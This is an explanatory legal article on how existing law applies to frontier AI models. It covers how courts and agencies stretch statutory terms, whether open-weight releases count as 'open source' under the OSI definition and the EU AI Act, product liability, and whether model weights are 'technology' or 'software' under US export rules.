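# Old legal terms applied to frontier AI models: open source, software, export and other cases

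## What does it mean to stretch a legal term, and who decides whether the stretch holds?

Governments regulate advanced artificial intelligence largely with laws written for other things. Export officials ask whether an AI model is "software" or "technology". Judges in copyright cases ask whether it contains a "copy" of a book, and product safety authorities ask whether its maker has placed a "product" on the market. These questions are most urgent for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, because few statutes mention them and officials want to act soon.

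Stretching a legal term means reading it to cover something its drafters did not have in mind, without changing the text. The expression is neutral, since some stretches turn out to be the right reading of the law and courts reject others.

### One file, several labels

Most of an AI model's value is in a file of numbers called weights. The model learns them in training, a long computation over huge amounts of text and other data. A fairly short program does arithmetic with the weights to turn a user's question into an answer. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

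A developer can let the public use a model in two main ways. In an open-weight release, it posts the model's weights for anyone to download and cannot recall the copies. With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's servers, and people send questions and receive answers through a website or programming interface, which the provider can cut off at any time. Many legal verbs, including "export" and "distribute", imply that a thing moves from one person to another, but hosted access doesn't transfer the weights to the user.

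Several legal terms can apply to the same file of model weights. Export law might treat it as software, because a computer uses it, or as technology, which in export rules means information that people need to develop, produce or use something. If it is a product, its maker may owe safety duties and compensation for defects. If it is a copy of the works in its training data, the maker may need permission from their authors, a point on which courts have already disagreed. A developer in the United States can also argue that publishing weights is speech, which the First Amendment protects. These labels don't exclude one another, so if a court in an injury case rules that the file is not a product, that doesn't settle how export law treats it.

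### The settled core and the doubtful edge

The British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gave the best-known account of why such questions arise. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he imagined a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that a general word needs a core of settled meaning, or nobody could use it to lay down a rule. Around the core lies a "penumbra" of cases that share some features with the standard one and lack others, and new inventions keep adding to them. Logic cannot settle these cases, because someone must first "take the responsibility of deciding" what counts as a vehicle. In Hart's view, a sound decision in the penumbra draws on some idea of what the law ought to be.

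Lon Fuller, a Harvard professor, attacked the supposedly easy core. He asked about patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any dictionary definition, yet it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out, and Fuller held that nobody can tell without asking what the rule is for. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, treats the exchange as a dispute about how much weight to give a rule's language against its purpose, and at a deeper level about how formal to make a legal system. Schauer adds that Hart almost certainly took his example from a 1931 Supreme Court case, which held that an aeroplane was not a "vehicle" under a federal law against moving stolen vehicles across state lines.

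Model weights are a borderline case for most of the terms above. Like ordinary software, they are digital files that a computer uses, but no programmer wrote them line by line, and nobody can read them as instructions.

A legislature can change what a legal term covers by amending the text, but that takes a majority and usually a lot of time, while stretching the term takes neither. A stretch is also easier to undo, since the next official can go back to the old reading or a judge can reject the new one. It can surprise people, because officials who reinterpret a law present the new reading as what the law meant all along.

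The direction of the stretch also matters. Stretching a control applies a restriction or duty to something new, as when an agency interprets an old export rule to cover model weights. A company stretches an exemption when it claims that an exception lawmakers wrote for open-source software also covers its model. The same term can have both effects. For example, US export rules restrict some software but exclude most software that its maker has already published, so classifying weights as "software" can bring them under the rules and then help to exclude them.

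### Who does the stretching

Courts can stretch a term only when somebody sues. Agencies can act without a lawsuit by issuing rules or guidance, or by writing to a single firm, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it used export law to cut off two AI models.

Legislatures stretch legal terms by borrowing them from older law. The drafters of the EU's AI Act took the phrase "placing on the market" from product law and applied it to AI models. A borrowed phrase tends to keep its old meaning, but how much of it is open to argument. In the tariff case discussed later in this section, the US government argued that when Congress reused the wording of an older wartime trade statute in 1977, it also adopted a 1975 appeal ruling that read the wording to allow import surcharges. The Supreme Court replied that one specialised court's limited opinion had not settled the meaning firmly enough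 for Congress to have adopted it.

Companies stretch terms by choosing a label and acting on it, and the label can last for years before anyone tests it. Some American firms that sold home-assembly gun kits maintained that a kit was not a "firearm", so they sold kits without licences, background checks or serial numbers. Police sent about 1,600 untraceable home-made guns to the federal government for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. A federal agency issued a rule against the practice in 2022, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2025.

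### Who has the last word in the United States

Judges decide what a federal statute means, Congress can rewrite the statute if it disagrees with their reading, and the Constitution limits them both. For forty years, though, the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 pollution case, gave agencies an advantage in interpreting statutes. A court first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the question at issue. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even one that the judges would not have chosen or that reversed the agency's own recent position.

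The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended *Chevron* deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. The Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires judges to use their own judgment on questions of law, and that only a statute's best reading is permissible. The government had defended *Chevron* on the grounds that agencies know their subject, keep the law uniform across the country, and are better placed than judges to make policy. Chief Justice Roberts answered that courts routinely handle technical statutes with the parties' help, and that an agency's view may still persuade them, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the statute was enacted and has held to it since. Officials who want to apply an old statute to frontier models will have a harder time persuading courts on this basis, because their reading will be new.

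Agencies still have room in two respects. First, Congress can expressly authorise an agency to define a term, or use a flexible word such as "appropriate". The court then checks only that the agency stayed within the limits of its authority and reasoned properly. AI disputes therefore depend heavily on how much discretion a given statute gives the agency. Second, a word with a fixed meaning can come to cover new things. In the 2018 case from which *Loper Bright* took the principle that a statute keeps its original meaning, the Court added that changes in the world can bring new applications. "Money", for example, always means a medium of exchange, but what serves as one can change.

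Under the major questions doctrine, the Court also wants clear authorisation before it reads an ambiguous phrase as a grant of vast economic or political power. In 2022 it declined to read a power to ensure safe workplaces as authorising a vaccine mandate for 84 million Americans, and in 2023 it declined to read a power to "waive or modify" loan rules as covering the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt.

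The most recent big test came on 20 February 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which presidents use for sanctions, lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" the "importation" of property. President Trump relied on those two words, which stand sixteen words apart, to impose tariffs of at least 10% on goods from all trading partners and for a time 145% on most Chinese goods. The Court rejected this reading by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that when Congress delegates tariff powers, it uses the word "duties" and sets limits on them. The government could not point to any other statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax, and no president had found a power to tax in IEEPA in half a century.

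The six justices in the majority agreed on the result but not on all of the reasoning. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined Roberts in relying on the major questions doctrine. Justice Kagan, with Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought the ordinary tools of interpretation were enough. Justice Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. Roberts's answer relied on Congress's exclusive power to tax and left open the question of other powers that touch foreign affairs. The majority also did not define the outer limits of "regulate". An order that blocks or prohibits a transaction in AI models would rest on different verbs in the same list, so the ruling helps opponents of such an order less than they might hope.

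These decisions make it somewhat harder to stretch a control than to stretch an exemption. An official who claims a new power has to show that the best reading of the statute supports it and, if the power is great enough, perhaps that the statute grants it clearly. A company that claims an exemption also needs the best reading, but the major questions doctrine doesn't apply to its claim, and courts don't defer to the agency that opposes it.

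### Bump stocks and gun kits

Two cases, nine months apart, show how this works in practice. Both are about the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which administers the federal gun laws.

In 1934 Congress defined a "machinegun" as a weapon that shoots "automatically more than one shot" by "a single function of the trigger". A bump stock lets a semiautomatic rifle slide back and forth with its own recoil, so that the trigger repeatedly hits the shooter's stationary finger and the rifle can fire 400 to 800 rounds a minute. ATF had concluded more than ten times that such a rifle was not a machinegun. Then in October 2017 a gunman with bump stocks killed 58 people and wounded over 500 at a Las Vegas concert. Members of Congress proposed bans within days, but none passed. ATF instead reinterpreted the 1934 definition, and in 2018 it ordered owners to destroy or surrender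 their bump stocks within 90 days or face prosecution. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who supported a ban, warned that it required legislation.

In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court struck down the rule classifying bump stocks as machineguns by six votes to three. Justice Thomas reasoned that the trigger resets between shots, so each shot takes a separate "function of the trigger", and that the firing is not automatic because the shooter must keep pushing the rifle forward. He added that Congress could have defined machineguns by their rate of fire but had not. In a strong dissent, Justice Sotomayor read the phrase as the shooter's single act of starting the gun. She cited the 1934 testimony of the president of the National Rifle Association, who had used "a single pull of the trigger" as its equivalent, and argued that the majority's reading would let manufacturers get around the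 law.

Justice Alito joined the majority but conceded that the Congress of 1934 would have seen no material difference between the two weapons. He added that Congress might already have amended the law if ATF had kept to its earlier view. Bills did stall while ATF was preparing the rule and while it was in force, which is consistent with his guess but doesn't prove it, because Congress lets gun bills die for many reasons.

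In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled against the sellers of gun kits. The Gun Control Act of 1968 defines a "firearm" to include any weapon, "including a starter gun", that will fire, is designed to, or "may readily be converted" to do so. Justice Gorsuch, writing for seven justices, concluded that at least some kits meet this definition. His main example was the "Buy Build Shoot" pistol kit, which a person who had never seen one before turned into a gun in 21 minutes with common tools. He observed that people often use the word for a man-made thing before the thing is finished, as when someone calls a flat-pack box from IKEA a table. He also reasoned that Congress had named the starter gun as a weapon, although it fires blanks and a novice needs up to an hour to convert it, so a kit that takes less work must count too. Gorsuch accepted that this reading has limits, since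 nobody calls a pile of logs a table.

Both rules served public safety and departed from ATF's earlier practice, and the agency got no deference in either case. The outcomes differed mainly because of the statutory text. In 1934 Congress described a mechanism, so a device that produced nearly the same result by another mechanism fell outside the definition. The 1968 definition covered what an object could easily become and gave a benchmark for comparison. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) likewise treats the two cases as evidence that statutory wording now decides such disputes. It also helped ATF that the plaintiffs in *VanDerStok* argued that no kit could ever be a firearm, since one clear example was enough to defeat that claim. Sellers of less complete kits can still sue.

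A court can accept that a statute covers something new and still find that applying it is unconstitutional. In August 2026, a federal judge permanently barred ATF from enforcing parts of the same ghost gun rule against Defense Distributed and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026). Law360's *ATF's Ghost Gun Rule Found Unconstitutional By Texas Judge* reported that the judge found the restrictions conflicted with a colonial tradition of making guns at home. Officials who succeed in applying an old statute to model weights would face a similar constitutional challenge if judges accept that publishing weights is speech.

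### The European contrast

EU judges are closer to Fuller's view. The Court of Justice of the European Union reads a provision by its wording, its context and the objectives of the law it belongs to. The wording carries less weight than in Washington, partly because EU legislation exists in 24 official languages with equal authority. In 2021 the Court had to decide whether "goods", in a 1986 directive that protects commercial agents, included software that customers downloaded under a permanent licence. It held that they did, partly because excluding such software would weaken the protection the directive gives agents. The English Court of Appeal had ruled the opposite in the same dispute three years earlier, because it took goods to be things a person can touch.

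## When does an open-weight model count as "open source", and what depends on the answer?

"Open source" began as a programmers' term and later entered law. In the 1980s and 1990s some programmers began to write licences that use copyright to give permission rather than refuse it. In the late 1990s a non-profit, the Open Source Initiative (OSI), listed the conditions a licence must meet to count as open source. EU lawmakers have since used the phrase in the AI Act and a 2024 directive on defective products. Both laws spare open-source developers certain duties, but neither includes the phrase in its list of defined terms. AI companies now use "open source" for models whose weights anyone can download.

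### What programmers meant by it

Programmers write programs as source code, which other programmers can read. A compiler translates it into machine instructions, which are very hard for a person to follow. Someone who has only the machine instructions can use the program but will struggle to find out why it crashes, let alone fix it. An open-source licence lets anyone use the program for any purpose, study it, change it and pass it on, so the publisher has to supply the source code. OSI requires the "preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program", so a company can't comply by publishing scrambled code. Publishers may sell copies of open-source programs, although buyers can then give them away.

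### Why weights are an awkward fit

The developer of a language model also writes code, but the model's abilities are in the weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it briefly on new examples, for instance to answer questions about one country's tax law. Fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did, and most people adapt models this way, so the weights are the preferred form for making many changes.

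Suppose, though, that the model gives wrong drug doses. The weights contain no faulty line of code for a programmer to fix. Programmers can fine-tune the model on correct answers and test it again, but they won't know what else they have changed. To trace the error they would need the training data, and to be sure of removing its cause they would have to retrain the model from scratch, which takes the data, the training code and a great deal of computing power. Most companies that publish weights don't publish the training data. What counts as a model's source code therefore depends on the change somebody wants to make.

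### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The definition keeps the four freedoms used for software, so people must be able to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. It also specifies the preferred form for making changes to a system that learns from data, which requires developers to release the weights and the complete code used to filter the data and to train and run the model.

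The developer has to provide "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It covers where the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, which parts are public and where to find them, and which parts are for sale. Data that the developer can't lawfully share may stay private if the description is complete. The same test applies to anything labelled "open source weights", so a company can't avoid these requirements by applying the label only to the weights.

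Several prominent figures in the free-software world objected that a description of the data is not enough. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original open-source definition for software, saw no need for a new one. According to FOSS Force, a news site on free software, Perens would treat the training data as the model's source code and apply the old conditions to it. The Free Software Foundation (FSF), the oldest organisation in the field, argued similarly in slides for FOSDEM, a conference of open-source developers, that training data should be free and that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch. In a statement quoted by FOSS Force (2025), the FSF said it would call a model nonfree if the patients' records used to train it were withheld, but that using the model could be "ethically excusable" if it helps to diagnose disease.

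The fullest criticism came from Kühn (2024), a campaigner at the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free-software projects. *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* argued that the public can't reproduce a model without its training set, and that OSI had dropped the requirement to release it because OSI saw no point in a definition that no existing system could meet. Kühn also thought it was too early to write a definition. Programmers had used free software for more than a decade before anyone defined open source, whereas in 2024 OSI had only a handful of large language models to study. He thought the mistake would be hard to undo, because OSI would struggle to withdraw the label from systems whose makers had come to rely on it. He wanted OSI to call the text "recommendations" for the time being. He did not claim to know the right answer on data,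 and guessed that finding one would take at least a decade.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) replies in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that comparing training data to source code is misleading. Programmers write the Linux kernel and can reliably rebuild it from its source code, but even the developers of a large model can't reliably repeat their own training. OSI's stronger argument is legal. Privacy rules protect medical records, and a text that is in the public domain in one country may be under copyright in another. All Things Open, which also defended the definition, pointed out that EU copyright exceptions let developers train on protected works but not redistribute them. OSI argued that if "open source" required developers to share all their training data, open developers could use only a small part of what their closed competitors use, and there might be no open-source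 medical AI at all. With a good description of the data, a hospital could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records.

The legal argument convincingly explains why some data must stay private, and the definition doesn't excuse developers who could share their data but would rather not. But with only a description of the data, outsiders can't check that the description is accurate or find the documents from which a model learned something harmful. Some developers may also be unable to redistribute their data because they obtained it illegally, as pabs (2025) suggested in *Back to basics*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN.

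The comment came from a discussion of Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system and applies its own rules on what counts as free. In 2025 its members considered a proposal under which, Debian noted, a model could meet OSI's definition and still fail Debian's rules. The project dropped the proposal that May, so the stricter view did not become its official policy.

### Three releases put to the test

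OSI's volunteers tested about a dozen models against the definition in 2024. Five passed, all of them from research groups or intended largely for research. OSI does not certify models, and it described the results as part of the drafting process.

Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, does not count as open source. The licence, which Meta wrote itself, bans a list of uses and requires any company that already had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out to ask Meta for a separate licence. Meta also kept the training data private, so the model would not have qualified even without these restrictions. Llama 4, from 2025, has the same 700 million user threshold, and Meta withholds the rights to its image-reading models from people and companies based in the EU.

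The French company Mistral released Mixtral under Apache 2.0, a standard open source software licence that lets people use, change and sell the work for any purpose. Mixtral still did not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI, because Mistral did not release the training code or detailed information about the training data. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, also have an Apache licence and undisclosed training data.

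OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, passed when the Open Source Initiative tested models against its definition of open source AI. The institute published the weights, training data and code, along with snapshots of the model from intermediate stages of training. It did much the same for Olmo 3 in November 2025. A researcher investigating an odd answer from OLMo can search the text it was trained on, which is impossible with Llama or Mixtral.

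Many open-weight models have licences that forbid certain uses, such as generating harmful content. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) lists the Llama family, Google's Gemma family and many models from the Chinese company DeepSeek among them. Whether a model counts as open source has to be checked for each release, because developers can change licences between releases, as DeepSeek did when it put its R1 model under the permissive MIT licence in January 2025.

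### Who may use the label

Meta has called its Llama models open source for years. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported in 2024 that they did not meet OSI's definition. OSI slides from January 2025, published by the OSPO Alliance, a group that promotes open-source software in organisations, classed Llama, Mixtral, IBM's Granite and many other commercial models as not meeting the definition. Meta replied that no single definition of open source AI exists and that definitions made for software don't capture how complicated today's models are.

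Meta has a point, since even the people who reject its usage can't agree on a definition. It can also argue that people who download Llama get most of what they want from open source, because they can run it, adapt it and build a business on it without paying. Critics object that the licence leaves out the rights that protect users from the publisher. Meta's largest rivals need its permission, and a start-up that outgrows the threshold can keep the version it built on but has to negotiate for later ones. Open-source licences exist partly to prevent that. OSI can object to Meta's use of the label but can't stop it, because, as Kühn observed, OSI never obtained a trademark in "open source".

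A second dispute concerns licences that forbid harmful uses. The French government's digital regulation centre has said it prefers open models whose licence "does not allow unethical usage". OSI insists that open source must permit use for any purpose, and in 2026 the FSF went further, calling licences that restrict harmful uses unethical. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses Are Unethical* reports its objection that such licences limit users without giving them the training data and source code they would need to control the software. The disagreement is awkward for AI safety, because a ban on using a model to plan attacks looks like the least a careful developer could do, yet it stops the model from counting as open source in the sense that programmers defend. It is also doubtful how much the ban achieves, as the developer is unlikely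 to find out who breaks it.

### The exemptions in the EU's AI Act

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* counts four provisions in the Act with exemptions for open-source developers. The broadest on paper is Article 2(12), which excludes AI systems under free and open-source licences from the whole Act. A system here is the finished application, such as a chatbot, as opposed to the model inside it. The exemption doesn't cover prohibited systems, high-risk systems, or systems with transparency duties under Article 50. Chatbots have such duties, because people must know that they are talking to a machine, so the developer of an open-source chatbot gains very little. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the exemption surprisingly limited.

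For the models themselves, the important exemption is Article 53(2). Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption in the European Commission's *Article 53* removes only the first two duties, and a related one spares non-EU developers from appointing a representative in the EU. Lawmakers kept the copyright policy and the summary because, as *Recital 104* of the Act explains, an open licence doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data, which is also the point OSI's critics make. The EU deals with missing data by requiring every provider to disclose something about it, without changing the meaning of "open source".

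To qualify, a provider has to release the model under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and has to publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The Act gives little further detail, so the European Commission (2025) added some in its July guidelines. A licence fails if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users. That last condition rules out Llama. Mixtral's licence passes, although the model failed OSI's test.

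The Commission departs from OSI and the FSF on safety, and its reading lets a developer take some precautions without losing the exemption. A licence may ban uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the ban is proportionate and doesn't unfairly single out particular groups. The provider may also verify who its users are before letting them download the model, but may not discriminate against them by country of origin.

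The EU is stricter than OSI about making money from a model. *Recital 103* denies the exemption to components that are sold or "otherwise monetised", for example through technical support or services on a software platform. A company could sell copies of a model with all its data and code and still satisfy OSI, but it would lose the EU exemption. Under the Commission's guidelines, monetisation includes licences that are free for academics but paid for businesses, compulsory support contracts, hosting only on the provider's own platform with fees or advertisements, and most collection of personal data in return for access. But the guidelines allow paid support and premium versions that users can do without. Here the Commission, which also enforces the rule, stretches the exemption slightly beyond what the recital's wording suggests, and this suits companies that give away weights and earn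 money from services around them.

The Court of Justice can reject the Commission's reading. It could follow the recital more closely or, as EU judges tend to do, interpret the exemption by its purpose. *Recital 102* gives two purposes. Open models can support research and growth, and they "ensure high levels of transparency and openness" when the provider publishes the weights, architecture and usage information. A judge concerned with transparency might question how much the weights alone reveal, but Article 53(2) requires no more than these items, and requiring the training data as well would take a bold reading.

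The exemption in Article 53(2) doesn't apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than a set amount of computation. Whatever the licence, developers of these models have all the ordinary duties plus further ones, including evaluating the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents. In EU law, the "open source" label therefore matters least for the models that most worry safety researchers, and mainly affects how much paperwork the makers of mid-sized models have to do. *Open Source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, warned that the Act's minimal notion of openness invites "open washing", in which a company claims the label while keeping restrictions in its licence. The 2025 guidelines closed part of that gap by excluding licences with user thresholds, but they did nothing about withheld data.

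### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the open-source wording of Article 2(12) did not change. Article 53(2) also kept its exemption.

The larger change was in enforcement, because providers have had to comply since August 2025 but the Commission could not punish anyone for the first year. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that from 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 2 and Mixtral, have until August 2027 to comply.

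The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been very cooperative until then, and that the requests show it now expects companies to have classified their models and prepared their documents. A company that wrongly relied on the open-source exemption would be missing the technical documentation. The office also opened a channel for complaints, and the Act lets companies that build on a model lodge one, so a dissatisfied customer could be the first to challenge a claim that a model is open source.

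### Liability for damage

Whether software counts as "open source" also affects who pays when it injures someone. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. To protect volunteers and researchers, it exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, an injured person can claim from that manufacturer but not from the volunteer. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

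Whether the directive covers an open-weight model depends partly on whether the company releasing the weights supplies them commercially. It does if it charges a price or takes personal data in exchange, and the directive also covers products that a company supplies free of charge as part of its business. Meta or Mistral would find it hard to argue that a release that promotes the company's services is non-commercial. The Allen Institute has a much better case, since supply by non-profits normally falls outside the directive.

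The other question goes back to Perens and OSI. The directive describes free and open-source software as software "whereby the source code is openly shared". If a model's source code is its training data, most open-weight models don't fit this description. The developer's lawyer would answer that the phrase comes from the preamble, that the drafters had ordinary programs in mind, and that the exclusion is meant to encourage sharing. A court may never have to settle this, because most developers with enough money to be worth suing are companies, and the commercial test will usually decide the case first.

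### Do the reasons for favouring open source apply to weights?

Programmers defend open-source software because anyone can inspect and repair it, and lawmakers could leave it alone because most of its mistakes did limited harm. How far these reasons apply to model weights matters outside the EU too, because US export rules exclude much software that its maker has already published, and China's draft export list of October 2026 accommodates open-source releases.

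Open weights allow some of the inspection that open source code allows. Nobody can read weights as they would read source code, but outsiders who have them can test the model as often as they like, look at its internal activity, alter it and publish what they find. With hosted access, researchers see only the model's answers, and the provider can refuse them as customers or change the model in the middle of a study. Independence from the provider matters a good deal because a model's makers have reasons to overlook its faults.

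The wider case for openness is strong too. In July 2026, 32 technology companies and industry groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and the Linux Foundation, made that case in a joint statement. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) summarised their arguments. Organisations that run a model themselves keep control of their data and don't depend on one supplier. Competition lowers prices and spreads the gains from AI more widely. Attackers already use advanced AI, so network defenders need models of comparable strength. Closed models aren't automatically safe, because if everyone relies on a few of them, one failure affects everyone. These arguments aren't wrong just because some signatories profit from open models, as Nvidia does by selling the chips that run them.

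The statement also conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it has released them, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. This weakens the comparison with software. When the maintainers of an open-source program find a security flaw, they publish a fix, and an old copy mainly endangers the people who keep using it. If a model turns out to be good at helping people break into computers, the danger comes from users who want that version. They have no reason to install an update, and they can use fine-tuning to remove the refusals that the developer built in. Honest users benefit from being able to keep a model whatever its supplier later decides, but this also means the developer can't take it back from criminals.

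Supporters of openness can reasonably reply that some ordinary software is also dangerous and permanent. In 2021, a flaw in Log4j, a small open-source component, sent companies worldwide searching their systems for copies. Lawmakers continued to favour open source for the sake of research and transparency, without claiming that it was harmless. Releasing another model also adds little risk if a comparable one can already be downloaded, as is the case for most open-weight releases. This argument is much weaker for the first release of a dangerous ability, and if the developer has misjudged that release, neither the developer nor a regulator can take it back.

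Under the AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider to recall a model from the market. A provider of hosted access can comply within minutes, but Mistral or Meta could only delete the download page for an open-weight model. The checks that matter for such a model are therefore those done before release, and the Act requires them for models with systemic risk regardless of the licence.

Below that level, the exemption frees developers from having to record how they tested the model and what they found. Lawmakers justified this by the transparency of open models, but publishing weights doesn't reveal test results, and users get only a general account of what the model can do and where it fails. The AI Office can partly make up for this loss by asking the provider for information or by downloading the weights and testing the model itself.

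## Are model weights "technology" or "software" under export law, and is using a model an export?

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) restrict exports from the United States of civilian items that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Officials who want to apply the regulations to a frontier model have to show that the model is a kind of item the rules cover and that somebody has exported it.

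The EAR cover nearly everything in the United States and nearly everything of US origin abroad, but most of it needs no licence. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of sensitive items, each with a classification number. Items not on the list fall into a residual class called EAR99, and exporters can send them to most destinations without a licence. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) explains that controls on particular users and uses still apply to these items, so an unlisted item may need a licence if it is going to a foreign military intelligence service.

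### Six definitions

These are the working meanings of six terms in mid-2026, drawn from BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* and BIS's *Definitions of Terms*.

| Term | Section | Meaning in plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 772.1 | Information that people need to develop, produce, use, operate, install, maintain or repair an item |
| Software | 772.1 | One or more computer programs, fixed in a tangible medium |
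| Export | 734.13 | Sending or taking an item out of the United States in any way, plus deemed exports |
| Deemed export | 734.13(a)(2) and (b) | Releasing technology or source code, but not object code, to a foreign person inside the United States; it counts as an export to that person's latest country of citizenship or permanent residency |
| Release | 734.15 | Letting a foreign person inspect an item so that it reveals technology or source code, or exchanging either with them in speech or writing |
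| Published | 734.7 | Available to the public with no restrictions on passing it on; with a few exceptions, the EAR don't apply to published technology and software |

Object code is the version of a program that a computer runs.

### Technology, software or neither?

The short program that runs a model is plainly software, but the weights contain no instructions. They look more like technology, because they are information and nobody can operate the model without them. But the definition seems to assume a separate item which the information helps people to make or use, as a repair manual helps a mechanic to keep a jet engine running, and weights are closer to a part of the engine. Treating the model itself as the item would be circular, since the model consists mostly of its weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found a similar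 gap in the June 2026 letter that cut off two Anthropic models, because the Commerce Department never identified the items for which the models were necessary.

A note to the regulations' definition of technology lists "models" among the forms technology can take, along with blueprints, diagrams, formulae and tables. Mayer Brown traces the word back to at least 1996, and next to those other terms it evidently refers to things like a scale model of a wing or an engineer's equations. The Supreme Court has accepted that old words, such as "money", can come to cover new things, but that would not help the government much, because the note only lists forms. An AI model would still have to be information that somebody needs for some item.

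A judge could also decide that weights are neither software nor technology. Under a note to section 734.3, information that isn't technology falls outside the EAR, so the government would lose even a case about weights physically carried abroad on a disk. Legal commentators have not taken this view. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the weights "the actual technology item itself". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, named after one of the two Anthropic models, also treats access to weights as probably a release of technology. Their reading fits the purpose of export controls, since anyone who has the weights has the capability that worries officials.

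In a January 2025 rule, BIS described AI models as "software programs" but controlled their weights as technology, under a number containing an E rather than the D used for software. The two labels are compatible if the model is the program and the weights are information it needs. BIS would still have to choose between them if it put models in its temporary class for new items, as Mayer Brown suggests it could, because that class also has D and E versions.

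### Sending weights to a laboratory abroad

If a Californian developer sends its weights to a laboratory in Toronto, on disk or electronically, that is an export, provided that weights count as software or technology. It is less certain whether the developer needs a licence. Without their own entry on the control list, weights would normally be EAR99, and the developer could send them to Canada without a licence.

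Under section 734.18, sending or storing unclassified software or technology abroad is not an export if the sender encrypts it end to end to a set standard and doesn't deliberately keep it in an arms-embargoed country such as China. A developer could therefore keep an encrypted backup of its weights in Ireland. This exception would not cover running the model there for customers, because running it requires unencrypted weights. Giving a foreigner the password, knowing that it will open the file, requires the same permission as sending the file.

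### Letting a foreign employee handle them

When an Indian citizen on a work visa starts to work on the weights in the developer's San Francisco office, the developer makes a deemed export to India if the weights are technology, but not if they are software in the form of object code. The deemed export rule doesn't apply to permanent residents of the United States.

Model weights resemble object code in that machines use both and people can't read either. But weights aren't compiled from source code, and a processor multiplies by them rather than executing them. Object code is probably excluded because someone can run a program without learning how it works. An employee with the weights would also learn little about how to train such a model, but she could copy it, remove its safeguards or build on it. The exclusion was not written with that kind of file in mind, and no court has decided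 whether it covers weights.

Even if weights are technology, not every contact with them is a release. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release and that potential access is not one. An engineer who starts a computing job on the company's servers without opening the weights file may therefore have received no technology. Much depends on how the company sets its internal permissions.

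If BIS required licences for weights, the rule would not cover ordinary users of a company's hosted model, as Rozenshtein notes, but it would cover many of the company's own researchers. It could even shut out the people who know how to fix the fault that worried the government. That is a good reason to exempt employees from a control on weights, though it doesn't show that weights aren't technology.

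### Posting them on the internet

If the developer posts the weights for anyone to download, section 734.7 excludes them from the EAR. BIS lists posting on a public website as a way to publish, and the exclusion covers both published software and published technology, so it hardly matters which the weights are. A Chinese company can then download the model from an American site without a licence.

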